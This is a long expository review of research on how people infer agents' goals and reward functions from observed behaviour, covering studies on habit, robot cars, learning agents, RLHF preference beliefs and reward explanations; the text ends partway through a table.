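People often act out of habit, without planning. Someone who plans works out what each action will lead to, so she can use a new road as soon as she hears about it. Habits rely on values stored from past experience, so they don't change until the person has experienced something different.

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether observers allow for habit. They showed 264 people a map on which someone travelled from work to home by the shortest route, either two or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the commuter would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. More repetitions thus made people expect only slightly more habit. By comparison, Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions,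 most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

The commuter then ignored the shortcut, and participants had to explain why. This time 43% of those who had seen two trips mentioned something like habit or routine, as did 57% of those who had seen eight. So people know about habits and use them to explain behaviour afterwards, but give them little weight when predicting it. In a further experiment, which mentioned habit explicitly, 51 people estimated how likely a man was to keep to his old route after taking it for various numbers of days. Their average estimate rose with the number of days but levelled off at around 50%, even for 100 days.

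An observer who underestimates habit will infer preferences that people don't have. Suppose she at first thinks there is a 10% chance that the commuter dislikes the new road, in which case he will certainly avoid it. If he doesn't dislike it, she thinks there is a 15% chance that he will miss it out of habit, which is about what participants predicted after eight trips. When he doesn't take the road, her estimate of the chance that he dislikes it rises to 43%. If the real chance of missing it out of habit is 50%, as in the virtual mazes, her estimate should have risen only to 18%.

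### When a model and a person agree but are both wrong

Baker and colleagues designed the walks of the student who seemed to want Mexican food, just as they had designed the aliens' paths in 2009, so he had no real tastes to discover. They measured whether people interpreted the walks as the model did. Suppose a real student walked past the Korean truck to post a letter, saw the Lebanese truck on his way, and came back to the Korean truck for lunch. People and the model would both wrongly conclude that he had hoped for Mexican food, and they would agree as closely as before.

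The high correlations also describe groups rather than individuals. If eight people are certain that an alien wants A and eight are certain that it wants B, their average answer is the same as that of sixteen people who can't decide. A model that gives even odds would match the average perfectly in both cases, but in the first it wouldn't describe any of the people. Collette and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their models to each participant's choices, and Ibs and colleagues compare their models on individual routes.

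In the mazes and the truck scenes, the researchers also made the task easier by listing the possible goals. Participants watched a short path and then chose among three letters or three trucks, and they never had to think of a goal themselves. Goal inference is computationally easy with so few options, so success here doesn't show that people could infer a dozen interacting reward weights.

Participants in the maze experiments presumably also assumed that a longer walk takes more effort. Baker and colleagues built a cost for each step into their model but never explained it to participants. In the later paper, they suggest that people may be especially good at this kind of problem because humans have moved efficiently towards food throughout their evolution. When one person watches another do this, the observer's assumptions are likely to be true, so her conclusions may be correct as well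 as reasonable. But Baker and colleagues warn that people may also assume rationality in situations where others don't plan well.

A robot can plan well and still violate these assumptions, because it may avoid things for reasons that no person has. A delivery robot might avoid sunny squares because glare blinds its camera. Someone who judges its route by distance and effort would see an unnecessary detour, and would probably look for a goal in the shade to explain it.

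## How well do people recover a robot's reward by watching it?

A robot's developers know its reward function, so they can check whether people infer it correctly from watching the robot. This wasn't possible with the aliens in the mazes, which had no real preferences. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of check with a simulated self-driving car. People watched the car drive optimally in a few situations, then tried to recognise how it would drive in new ones.

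### One car with five weights

The car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, with one other car on the road. It has to either merge into the right lane or keep driving forward. By varying this goal and the other car's position and speed, Huang and colleagues produced 21,216 situations. In most of them the two cars never get in each other's way, so the car's driving reveals little about its weights. In the rest, it has a choice between two strategies:

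| Where the other car starts | What the self-driving car can do |
|---|---|
| In the right lane, when the self-driving car has to merge right | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| In front, in the same lane | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Behind, in the same lane | Change lanes, or speed up to keep its distance |

The reward function has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Huang and colleagues chose weights that kept the car from being overly cautious around other traffic. With these weights, it merges ahead of the other car in some situations and behind it in others, whichever gives the higher total reward.

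In the test, participants saw six new situations, one for each strategy in the table. For each, they chose among four trajectories, two from each of two strategies, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating. Someone who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 4 would average −2, or 0 if they always recognised the right strategy but guessed between its two trajectories.

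Huang and colleagues asked people to pick out the car's trajectory from four options, which is easier than predicting it from scratch. They didn't ask people to drive like the car, because people find it hard to drive like someone else. They also didn't ask for the weights, so the test measures prediction, and a person can predict correctly with the wrong weights, as with the mud penalty of 2.5.

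### What a person might count as a match

Huang and colleagues wanted to know what kind of observer people resemble. They wrote a program that chooses examples to teach one modelled observer. It picks the situation where watching the car would most increase the probability that this observer gives to the true weights, then adds more examples in the same way, up to ten. If people learn well from these examples, the modelled observer may describe people well.

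The program chose only one example for an observer who uses exact inference. Every other set of weights under consideration would have produced a different trajectory in the same situation, so the observer could rule them all out. To do the same, a person would have to know the best trajectory for each set of weights and notice the differences, some of which may be very small.

The other observers tolerate near misses. They compare the trajectory they saw with the best trajectory for each candidate set of weights, and they can measure the distance between the two by reward, by position on the road, or by strategy. Suppose an observer sees the car merge ahead and considers three candidates. (The numbers are illustrative.)

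| Candidate | Its best trajectory | Reward it would lose by driving as observed | Average distance from the observed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Merge ahead, exactly as observed | 0 | 0 m |
| Aggressive | Merge ahead with a smaller gap | 0.5 | 1 m |
| Cautious | Merge behind | 0.2 | 15 m |

An exact observer keeps only the moderate candidate. An observer who measures distance by reward and tolerates a loss of 0.3 also keeps the cautious one, because a cautious car would lose little by merging ahead. An observer who measures distance by position and tolerates 2 metres keeps the moderate and aggressive candidates, because their trajectories are similar. An observer who measures distance by strategy also keeps those two, and would keep the aggressive one no matter how small a gap it left, as long as it merged ahead.

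Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of updating. An all-or-nothing observer keeps a candidate if the distance $d$ is at most some tolerance $\tau$ and otherwise discards it. A gradual observer multiplies the candidate's probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. A gradual observer who measures distance by position, uses $\lambda = 1$ and starts from equal odds would put 73% on the moderate candidate, 27% on the aggressive one and almost nothing on the cautious one.

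Combining gradual updating with distance in reward gives the noisy-rational formula. When distance depends only on strategy, both ways of updating give the same result, because two trajectories either have the same strategy or don't. That leaves five approximate models to compare with the exact one.

### Which examples taught people best

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and divided them among the six models. They excluded 30 who couldn't say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were, which left 161. Among the approximate models, the examples were most helpful when distance was measured by position and least helpful when it was measured by reward, but the effect of the distance measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). All-or-nothing and gradual updating did about equally well.

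The best model combined distance in position with all-or-nothing updating. People who saw its examples scored significantly higher than people who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues selected this model because it did best of the five, which makes the result look stronger than it is. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

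Distance in reward did poorly even though it uses the noisy-rational formula, the usual model of an observer. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may confuse trajectories that look alike rather than trajectories that earn similar rewards. Their evidence is indirect because they compared how well each model's examples taught people, not how well each model predicted people's answers. They also didn't fit $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to people, but chose values that made the program show as many different examples as possible, provided the examples improved the modelled observer's belief by a minimum amount.

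Showing people more examples didn't help. The correlation between the number of examples and the score was only 0.03. In a follow-up, Huang and colleagues tested whether choosing examples helped at all. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations. To avoid a lucky or unlucky selection, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness for an exact observer. The best model's examples taught people somewhat better than these random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for an exact observer seemed to teach people worse than the random ones did.

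All of these people watched a car with the same weights, and every group saw at least one example, so the study can't separate what they learned by watching from what they already expected from their own driving. If the car had been unusually timid, their expectations might have misled them more, and different examples might have worked best.

### The strategy people hadn't seen

People tended to do well on a test question if they had seen an example of the strategy it tested. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge ahead but never behind tended to expect it to merge ahead every time.

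Inferring a trade-off shouldn't usually have this effect. Suppose the car merges ahead if the gap is large enough and otherwise merges behind. The true minimum gap is 30 metres, but an observer thinks it is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. For a gap of 20 metres, she gives a 60% chance to the right answer, merging behind, because three of the five candidates predict it. She then watches the car merge ahead with a gap of 60 metres. All five candidates predict this, so her estimate stays at 60%. A person who generalises from the behaviour itself learns that this car merges ahead, and now wrongly predicts that it will do so with a gap of 20 metres.

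A more informative example can mislead even an observer who infers the trade-off. If the car merges ahead with a gap of 40 metres, she correctly rules out a minimum of 50. Two of the remaining four candidates predict that the car will merge behind at 20 metres, so the chance she gives to the right answer falls to 50%, even though she is now more confident of the true minimum. People's scores could therefore have dropped even if they weren't copying. The drop does show that they weren't exact observers, because in simulations an exact observer could identify the weights from any of the sets of examples that Huang and colleagues used, including the random one, and would have answered every question correctly.

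People also showed little sign of applying what they learned in one kind of situation to another. The same five weights determine how the car merges and how it responds to a tailgater, so inferring them from merging should also help an observer predict the response to a tailgater. For each test question, Huang and colleagues counted how many examples people had seen of the correct strategy. If there were none, they subtracted one for each example of the opposite strategy. This count ignores examples from other kinds of situation, yet its correlation with people's scores was 0.83.

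Huang and colleagues devised the count after noticing the pattern, so they recruited 63 more people, of whom they kept 53, to test whether showing every strategy would help. One group saw the best model's examples plus extra ones to cover any missing strategies, and the other saw one random example of each strategy. The first group did significantly better than the people who had earlier watched the car in random situations (p = 0.049), but the second didn't (p = 0.159). The first result wouldn't be significant after a correction for even these two comparisons, and they acknowledge making no such correction. Across all four groups, they report a p-value of 0.07 for the benefit of covering every strategy, but the accompanying F statistic of 1.82 would correspond to about 0.18.

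The results suggest that a person needs to see both strategies, but they don't explain why. Huang and colleagues propose that people may learn the car's policy directly, or infer a reward function with more features than the model has. People may also reason in two steps, first guessing which strategy the car will use and then which trajectory within it. In a longer 2019 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues again concluded that their original models don't fully capture how people generalise, and proposed a stronger model.

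Learning each situation separately might be sensible with a less consistent car. Huang (2019) points out in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that teaching people an agent's objectives works only if the agent optimises them perfectly, because its trade-offs have to be the same everywhere. If a car is aggressive when merging and timid when tailgated, a passenger who remembers what it did in each case will predict it better than one who looks for a single set of weights.

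### When people infer and when they copy

Huang and colleagues could only guess at people's reasoning from their scores. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, also asked people how they had made their predictions. They divided 147 participants between two tasks. In one, a program chose treatments for simulated HIV patients, and participants saw each patient's treatment alongside bar graphs of six blood measurements. In the other, an agent moved around a 9-by-9 grid of coloured squares, and each of the five colours had a different reward.

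Participants studied a set of examples and then predicted nine further actions. About half saw examples from a program that assumed people would imitate, and the rest saw examples from one that assumed people would use IRL.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| People who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring a reward | 1 person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples for imitation | 45% | 38% |
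| Accuracy with examples for IRL | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a computer with examples that suit its method | 67–78% | 78–100% |

In the HIV task, most people copied, and examples meant for copying helped them significantly more. Copying was reasonable because people can't infer what a treatment is for without knowing how it changes the blood measurements. This is hard to see from twelve bar graphs, while on the grid it's easy to see where a move leads. Lage and colleagues chose the HIV task partly because they expected its complicated dynamics to make IRL harder for people, and they suggest that unfamiliarity may also encourage copying.

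On the grid, the 20 people who described inferring a reward got 66% of the actions right, while the 11 who described copying got 27%, which is only a little better than chance. Judging from the overall average, the rest, whose descriptions were too vague to classify, also got about 27%.

However, these people may not have inferred all five rewards. One said that the agent always seemed to be heading for a blue square and that they expected it to take the simplest path there. The best colour was worth ten times as much as the second best, so a person who spotted it could predict many moves without ranking the other colours. People also described their methods only after making their predictions, and those who understood the task best may have found it easier to explain what they did.

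There seems to be no direct replication of the driving study, but in a later experiment more people reasoned about rewards. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people about two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package, lost points for crossing mud and gained them at recharge stations. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. Participants watched optimal routes, predicted new ones, and saw the correct route whenever they were wrong. Two of the three groups, 25 people in total, also had to explain their answers.

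Fifteen of the 25 people mostly explained their answers in terms of features and costs, such as saying that a detour to a recharge station wasn't worth the extra distance. Only two mostly referred to earlier demonstrations. The others mostly restated the task, commented on how well they understood it, or gave explanations that fitted no category. The people who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robots' routes better, both immediately and about a day later, but the groups were small and Narayan didn't test the difference for significance.

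Narayan concludes that these explanations support the assumption that people learn about robots by IRL. They do show that many people think about trade-offs when asked to explain a robot's route. But having to explain an answer may make people think harder about trade-offs, and the 14 people in the third group gave no explanations to compare. A person can also mention the cost of mud without adjusting her estimate of it the way IRL requires.

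People's mistakes are hard to interpret too. Narayan looked at wrong answers that people gave about the same robots in an earlier study. On one question, most of the wrong answers followed one of two routes through the mud, when the robot should have gone around. Both routes had the same total reward, and both made sense if the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two moves. Someone who inferred too small a penalty for mud, or who forgot about the mud, would choose one of these routes. Asking people to estimate the penalty could have helped separate the two explanations.

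### Looking at the wrong features

All these models assume that the observer knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues left to future work the question of how a person and a robot could agree on those features.

Even telling people the features, as Lee and colleagues did, may not be enough. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent on the grid responded only to the colours of the squares, but some still thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. In the HIV task, some people compared the overall shapes of the bar graphs. Lage and colleagues suggest that people did worse than the computer models partly because they used different features. In the driving study, a passenger might think that the car merges behind others out of politeness. Although she saw the same trajectories as everyone else, she would be trying to estimate the weight of a feature that isn't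 in the car's reward function.

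## What do people infer while an agent is still learning?

The robots in these experiments had finished learning. A robot's reward function is harder to infer while the robot is still learning. If an observer sees only that it turns left at a gate, they can't tell whether it has found that the left-hand route gives more reward, underestimates the right-hand route after some bad luck there, or is exploring.

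### Choosing the option that looks worse

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by route A or route B, and gets a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. Route A has succeeded on 6 of 10 tries, and route B has failed on its only try. The robot estimates each route's value as its average reward so far, which is 0.6 for A and 0 for B. But one failure is weak evidence, so B could still be the better route.

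UCB1, a standard rule for this kind of problem, gives each option a score, which is its average plus a bonus for having few tries:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of tries and $k$ is the number of tries of that option. After 11 tries, A scores $0.6 + 0.69 = 1.29$ and B scores $0 + 2.19 = 2.19$, so the robot takes B even though it estimates that B is worse. If B fails again, its score drops to 1.58, still above A's 1.30, so the robot takes B again. If that try also fails, B's score falls just below A's.

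Exploration misleads an observer most when she sees only a short stretch of it. Someone who starts watching after the eleventh trip will see the robot take route B twice in a row. If she starts out thinking either route is equally likely to be the better one, and treats the robot as a noisy-rational agent that favours the better route by about 2.7 to 1, she will be 88% sure after those two trips that B is better. If she had watched from the beginning, she would have seen ten trips by A and three by B, and would have favoured A.

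### What people see in a learning robot

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of agents learning and asked what they thought was happening. They began by interviewing nine people, who watched a Q-learning agent find its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The participants readily described the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward function didn't include safety.

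This mistake is easy to make. In the standard version of the game, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit, but it still learns to avoid the holes because a fall ends the attempt. If it never slips, it has no reason to avoid a path right beside the holes, whereas an agent that valued safety would stay farther away. A teacher who thinks the agent already values safety may see no need to teach it to keep its distance.

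The second study had 34 participants and two tasks. In one, a cleaning robot that used Q-learning had to remove dirt, avoid breaking vases and find the exit. In the other, a robot arm that used a more complex algorithm had to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants watched three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each video, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered open questions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, giving 816 responses in total.

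People judged the robots' progress well. Their estimates rose from video to video, and they thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. Many also recognised exploration, describing the robots as moving at random or learning by trial and error. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last videos. But some people thought the cleaning robot calculated a path to the dirt, when this kind of Q-learner only looks up a stored estimate for each action. Hilpert and colleagues sorted these answers into themes but didn't score their accuracy.

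Before each task, the researchers told participants the robot's objectives and how its rewards worked. A participant who saw the robot hit a vase therefore knew that it was making a mistake or trying something out. Without that briefing, the participant might have wondered whether breaking vases was the robot's goal. The study shows that people can judge progress towards a goal they know, but it doesn't test whether they can recover an unknown reward function. Even after the briefing, some people said that the arm was trying to place the medicine safely, although its reward depended only on distance and delivery.

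People can also think an agent is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses gave teachers the impression that it was adapting. The teachers exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what the robot did later. Hilpert and colleagues' participants may have judged progress accurately because they could see the robots improve at the task and had no misleading gaze to distract them.

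### Rewards that people mean as messages

When the observer is also the teacher, misreading the agent can change what it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes an early experiment in which 18 people were asked to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but they could send positive or negative rewards with a mouse and attach them to particular objects. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

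Fifteen of the 18 people nevertheless rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was sitting on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Sophie was a Q-learner, so it credited each reward to the action it had just taken. If Sophie had just put the bowl down, a reward meant as a hint to pick it up would have raised its estimate of the value of putting it down.

People can evidently work out something about how an agent learns without knowing how best to teach it. Some corrected their understanding of Sophie during training. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects when they noticed that it made no difference, and they were right, because the algorithm ignored the object. Many also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in jumps after starting again, as Q-learners tend to. But they responded by giving more rewards as training went on, although a Q-learner benefits more from early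 ones.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied this use of rewards in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019). As Hilpert and colleagues describe the results, people strongly tend to use rewards to communicate with the agent. They seem to compare the policy they think the agent is following with the one they want, and reward it accordingly. A standard reinforcement learner learns to collect as much reward as it can instead of interpreting rewards as messages, and people's feedback can create what Ho and colleagues call positive reward cycles.

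For example, suppose a person is teaching a robot to walk from a gate to a door. She gives it 1 point for each step towards the door and takes away half a point for each step back. Another person would understand what she wants, but the robot can gain half a point each time it steps forward and back. If it discounts the future only slightly, it does better by repeating this loop than by reaching the door. Shaping bonuses that don't come from potentials cause the same problem. If she concludes that the robot hasn't understood and gives it more points for forward steps, she makes the loop more rewarding.

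### Misjudging what the agent can do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns from their preferences. Researchers usually assume that these preferences depend only on what people want. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that preferences also depend on what people think the agent can do.

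In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a robot can go to a safe place, which is worth 0, or to a risky place, where its next action either gains or loses 10 points. A person sees only the first step of each option and says which she prefers. If she thinks the robot will get the next action right 80% of the time, she values the risky step at 6 points on average and prefers it. But if the robot will get it right only 30% of the time, the risky step is worth −4, and her preference teaches the robot to take a step that loses points on average. She can also underestimate the robot and teach it to avoid the risky place when going there would gain points on average.

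To test whether such beliefs affect people's preferences, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed data from 46 in each group.

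People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This is some evidence that beliefs about ability influence preferences, but the experiment doesn't show how much those beliefs matter in ordinary training.

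People get a similar impression whenever they watch a learning agent's early attempts. For example, someone who sees an agent crash while it is learning to drive may prefer cautious driving from then on. An agent trained on her preferences may then never try the less cautious driving that would change her mind.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effect of a teacher's wrong beliefs about a robot that chose a fixed proportion of its moves at random on a grid with cliffs. When none of its moves were random, the robot scored 7.9 on average with a teacher who knew this and 3.5 with one who thought half were. When half were random, it scored −7.4 with a teacher who knew and −8.5 with one who thought none were. But when a tenth were random, a teacher who thought none were did better than one who knew the true figure.

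A person's false belief about an agent can also lead the agent to misunderstand what the person wants. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that would get stuck on a hardwood floor, so it cleans every room except the one with hardwood. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. If the robot assumes she knows, it could conclude that she dislikes having the other rooms cleaned. Gong and Zhang report that methods that ignore such false beliefs can learn the exact opposite of a person's true preferences.

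### What an algorithm needs to know about the learner

Several algorithms infer reward from an agent that is still learning. In most of this research, the learner is a person and the observer is a machine, but the information these algorithms require suggests what a human observer would need.

The learner's rule for choosing is important because different rules can lead to different actions after the same experience. These are the chances that four kinds of learner would take route B next, after six successes in ten tries with A and one failure with B:

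| Rule | How it chooses | Chance of taking B next |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | The highest average plus bonus | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | Each option with the probability that it is the best | 19% |
| Epsilon-greedy | The highest average, except for a random choice one time in ten | 5% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | The same option after a success, the other after a failure | 100% if the last try was a failure with A, otherwise 0% |

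(The figure for Thompson sampling assumes that the robot started out considering every success rate equally likely.)

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) measures how much worse an observer's estimates are when it doesn't know that the agent is learning. Simulated learners chose among four options with unknown success rates, and the observer saw five choices but none of the results. The paper scores the observer's estimate of the success rates on a scale where 0 is as good as not watching. For an epsilon-greedy learner, the observer scored 0.49 if it knew the learner's rule for choosing, and −0.23 if it thought the learner already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake. This assumption made the observer's estimate worse than not watching for three of the five kinds of learner.

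The easiest learner to interpret was the one that used win-stay-lose-shift, for which an observer who knew the rule scored 0.95. Each choice under this rule shows whether the previous one succeeded, although the rule isn't a very good way to learn because it never settles on the best option. For Thompson sampling, an observer who knew the rule scored only 0.02, having learned almost nothing from five choices.

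Chan and colleagues also had the observer help the learner. The observer saw which option the learner asked for, then decided which one to carry out. Over 50 rounds, an epsilon-greedy learner gained 2.1 points from a helper that correctly assumed its rule, but lost 4.0 with a helper that assumed the learner was already well informed. It also lost 2.2 points with a helper that assumed Thompson sampling, so knowing that the agent is learning isn't always enough.

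A helper that mistakes a learner's choices for its preferences can even stop it from learning. Suppose the learner always asks for the option with the best average so far, and the helper always carries out the option the learner has asked for most often. If a better option fails the first time, the learner may stop asking for it. The helper takes this as a settled preference and never tries the option either, so neither finds out that it was better.

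### When a learner reveals more than an expert

With the right model, an observer can sometimes learn more from a learner than from a trained agent. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of an agent with two buttons that produce apples or bananas. If each button is equally likely to produce either fruit, a trained agent doesn't care which it presses, and its choice reveals nothing about its tastes. A learner doesn't know the odds yet. If it gets an apple and presses the same button again, this is evidence that it likes apples.

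Giles and Chan also simulated four reward functions that differed only by shaping. As expected, the observer learned nothing from watching a trained agent but identified the right reward function from watching an agent learn over 500 trips. This learner's estimates started at zero, so shaping changed how its estimates for actions it had tried compared with those for actions it hadn't.

The observer in these simulations watched every trip from the start and saw what the learner came across. For each candidate reward function, it worked out what rewards the learner would have received and how its estimates would have changed. In a grid with 25 candidates, that meant updating 25 simulated learners. An observer that assumed the learner was already trained did little better than chance. Even after 181 trips, it gave the right candidate barely more than the 4% probability it began with, and its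 inferences were worst on the earliest trips. The observer that accounted for learning didn't need to know every detail of the learning rule. In one test, it gave the right candidate a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of values it might have assumed for one setting.

Other methods need different information. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's policy parameters (the numbers that determine its policy) after each update. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only states and actions, but it assumes a particular kind of update and a known, small learning rate. Jacq and colleagues make a simpler assumption in *Learning from a Learner* (2019), which Giles and Chan describe as later actions having higher value than earlier ones.

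An observer who knows only that the agent learns well has no guarantee of recovering much of its reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies no-regret learners, whose average reward approaches what they would have got by always acting optimally. UCB1 is one example. An observer can guess that such a learner prefers whatever it did last. She will be wrong when it explores, but apart from her first guess, her mistakes add up to no more lost reward than the learner's own.

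Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function from every such learner. Suppose a robot takes route A every time. It has no regret whether A is the only good route or all the routes are equally good, so the observer can't tell which is true. She can do better if the robot makes noisy-rational choices based on estimates that approach the truth. If she also knows $\beta$, she can infer the differences in reward between options from its mistakes, as she can with a trained robot, and her average error shrinks as she watches.

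### Do people have this information?

A person watching a robot in a yard can see where it goes and often what happens to it. She usually can't see its policy parameters, and she is unlikely to know its learning rate, its $\beta$ or its rule for exploring. If she wasn't there at the start, she also missed the experiences that shaped its current behaviour. The person in an alignment game would need much of this information too, because she is supposed to track what the robot believes about reward. None of these experiments asked people to infer an unknown reward function from a learner's behaviour, so it isn't clear how well they would do without this information.

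The assumption that an agent's later behaviour is better than its earlier behaviour is the easiest for people to use, because it doesn't require knowing how the agent learns. People also seem able to tell when a robot is improving, at least when they know its goal. Over a long period, the assumption is reasonable for most learners. But it fails for the robot that took route A ten times and then tried B again. An observer who gave more weight to the robot's latest trips would be relying on trips it made because it had so little information about B.

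## Which kinds of complexity make the inference harder?

People may infer a trained robot's reward function incorrectly because it has too many features, because the features mean nothing to them, because the robot's environment is too big, or because they are busy with something else. The studies of the self-driving car and the coloured grid can't separate these causes, because each used five features throughout. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper describes four kinds of complexity that an experiment could vary, and four ways to test what people have understood.

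### Four kinds of complexity

The examples here are illustrative:

| What varies | A simple case | A complex case |
|---|---|---|
| The number of features in the reward function | Only mud matters | Mud, gravel, noise, slopes and closeness to people all matter |
| How easy each feature is to interpret | Whether a square is muddy | How much the wheels' grip has varied over the last ten seconds |
| The size and structure of the environment | A small open yard | A warehouse with one-way aisles |
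| The other tasks the person has to do | She only watches the robot | She packs boxes while she watches |

Extra features multiply the number of candidate reward functions, and a bigger yard requires more planning for each one. But a bigger yard can also help the observer, because a robot that faces more varied choices reveals more about its weights.

If a feature is hard to interpret, a person watching the robot may never think of it, and then she won't infer the right reward function however long she watches. Having to pack boxes at the same time only reduces the attention she can give the robot. It doesn't change how much information the robot's actions provide or how much calculation the inference takes.

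### Four ways to test understanding

In a free response test, people describe the reward function in their own words. In a second test, they choose from a list the features they think it contains. The other two tests are about behaviour. In one, people choose which of several trajectories the robot would prefer, and in the other, they demonstrate the best trajectory themselves.

Researchers can score a demonstration by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible one:

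$$\text{regret} = R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)$$

Here $\xi^*$ is the optimal trajectory, $\xi_H$ is the person's, and $R$ is a trajectory's total reward under the true reward function. If the delivery robot's mud penalty is 3, the muddy route totals −7 and the dry one −6. Someone who thinks the penalty is 1 will draw the muddy route, so her regret is 1.

A regret of 1 could be large or small, depending on the task. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, therefore divide it by the gap between the best and worst possible trajectories:

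$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

A perfect demonstration scores 1 and the worst one, $\xi^-$, scores 0. If the worst route across the yard totals −16, the person who drew the muddy route scores 0.9, even though she thinks mud is only a third as bad as it really is.

In her thesis, Sanneman tested four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. She used factor analysis, which looks for scores that tend to rise and fall together, and found two components. One was how similar the features and weights were, and the other was how similar the resulting policies were.

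### Adding features

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. When a reward function had more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload. Telling people about the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but their workload was higher when they were given all or nearly all of the information.

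The next best approach was to give people abstractions, which group related features. For example, an explanation could include a single penalty for rough ground instead of listing mud and gravel separately. When the reward function was complex, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

The 2022 results on the number of features fit Sanneman and Shah's earlier doubt that people can always track what an agent believes, but those results come from people who received explanations. If direct information works at every level of complexity, much of the difficulty may lie in working out the reward function rather than in understanding it. People who only watch the agent would have to work it out themselves, so extra features might hinder them more.

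*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives some idea of how much people miss without direct information about reward. In its experiment, 124 people learned about an agent in a simple strategy game. The researchers tested two kinds of explanation, one showing where the agent's attention was focused and the other showing how much of each type of reward it expected. Only people who got both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

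The two user studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared a similar breakdown of expected reward with policy summaries, which are selected examples of an agent's behaviour. The breakdown was more useful for identifying the agents' priorities. Neither study was designed to test how people's understanding changes as a reward function gains features.

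### Simplifying a reward function

Abstractions, or simplified descriptions of the reward function, can leave out too much. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah wanted to measure how much of the reward function an abstraction loses and how much effort it takes to use.

In their main experiment, the reward function gave each square of a 5-by-5 grid a number between −1 and 1. They explained it with a heat map that divided the squares into between one and eight regions and coloured each region by its reward. The complexity of a map is the amount of information it gives about which square is which, measured in bits. If all squares are equally likely and each belongs to one region, then

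$$\text{complexity} = -\sum_z p_z \log_2 p_z$$

where $p_z$ is the share of the squares in region $z$. A single region has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal regions have 1 bit, and eight equal regions have 3. Distortion is the average squared error of someone who predicts each square's reward as well as the map allows, which means giving every square the average reward of its region.

Four squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1 are enough to show how the two measures differ:

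| Regions | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.748 |
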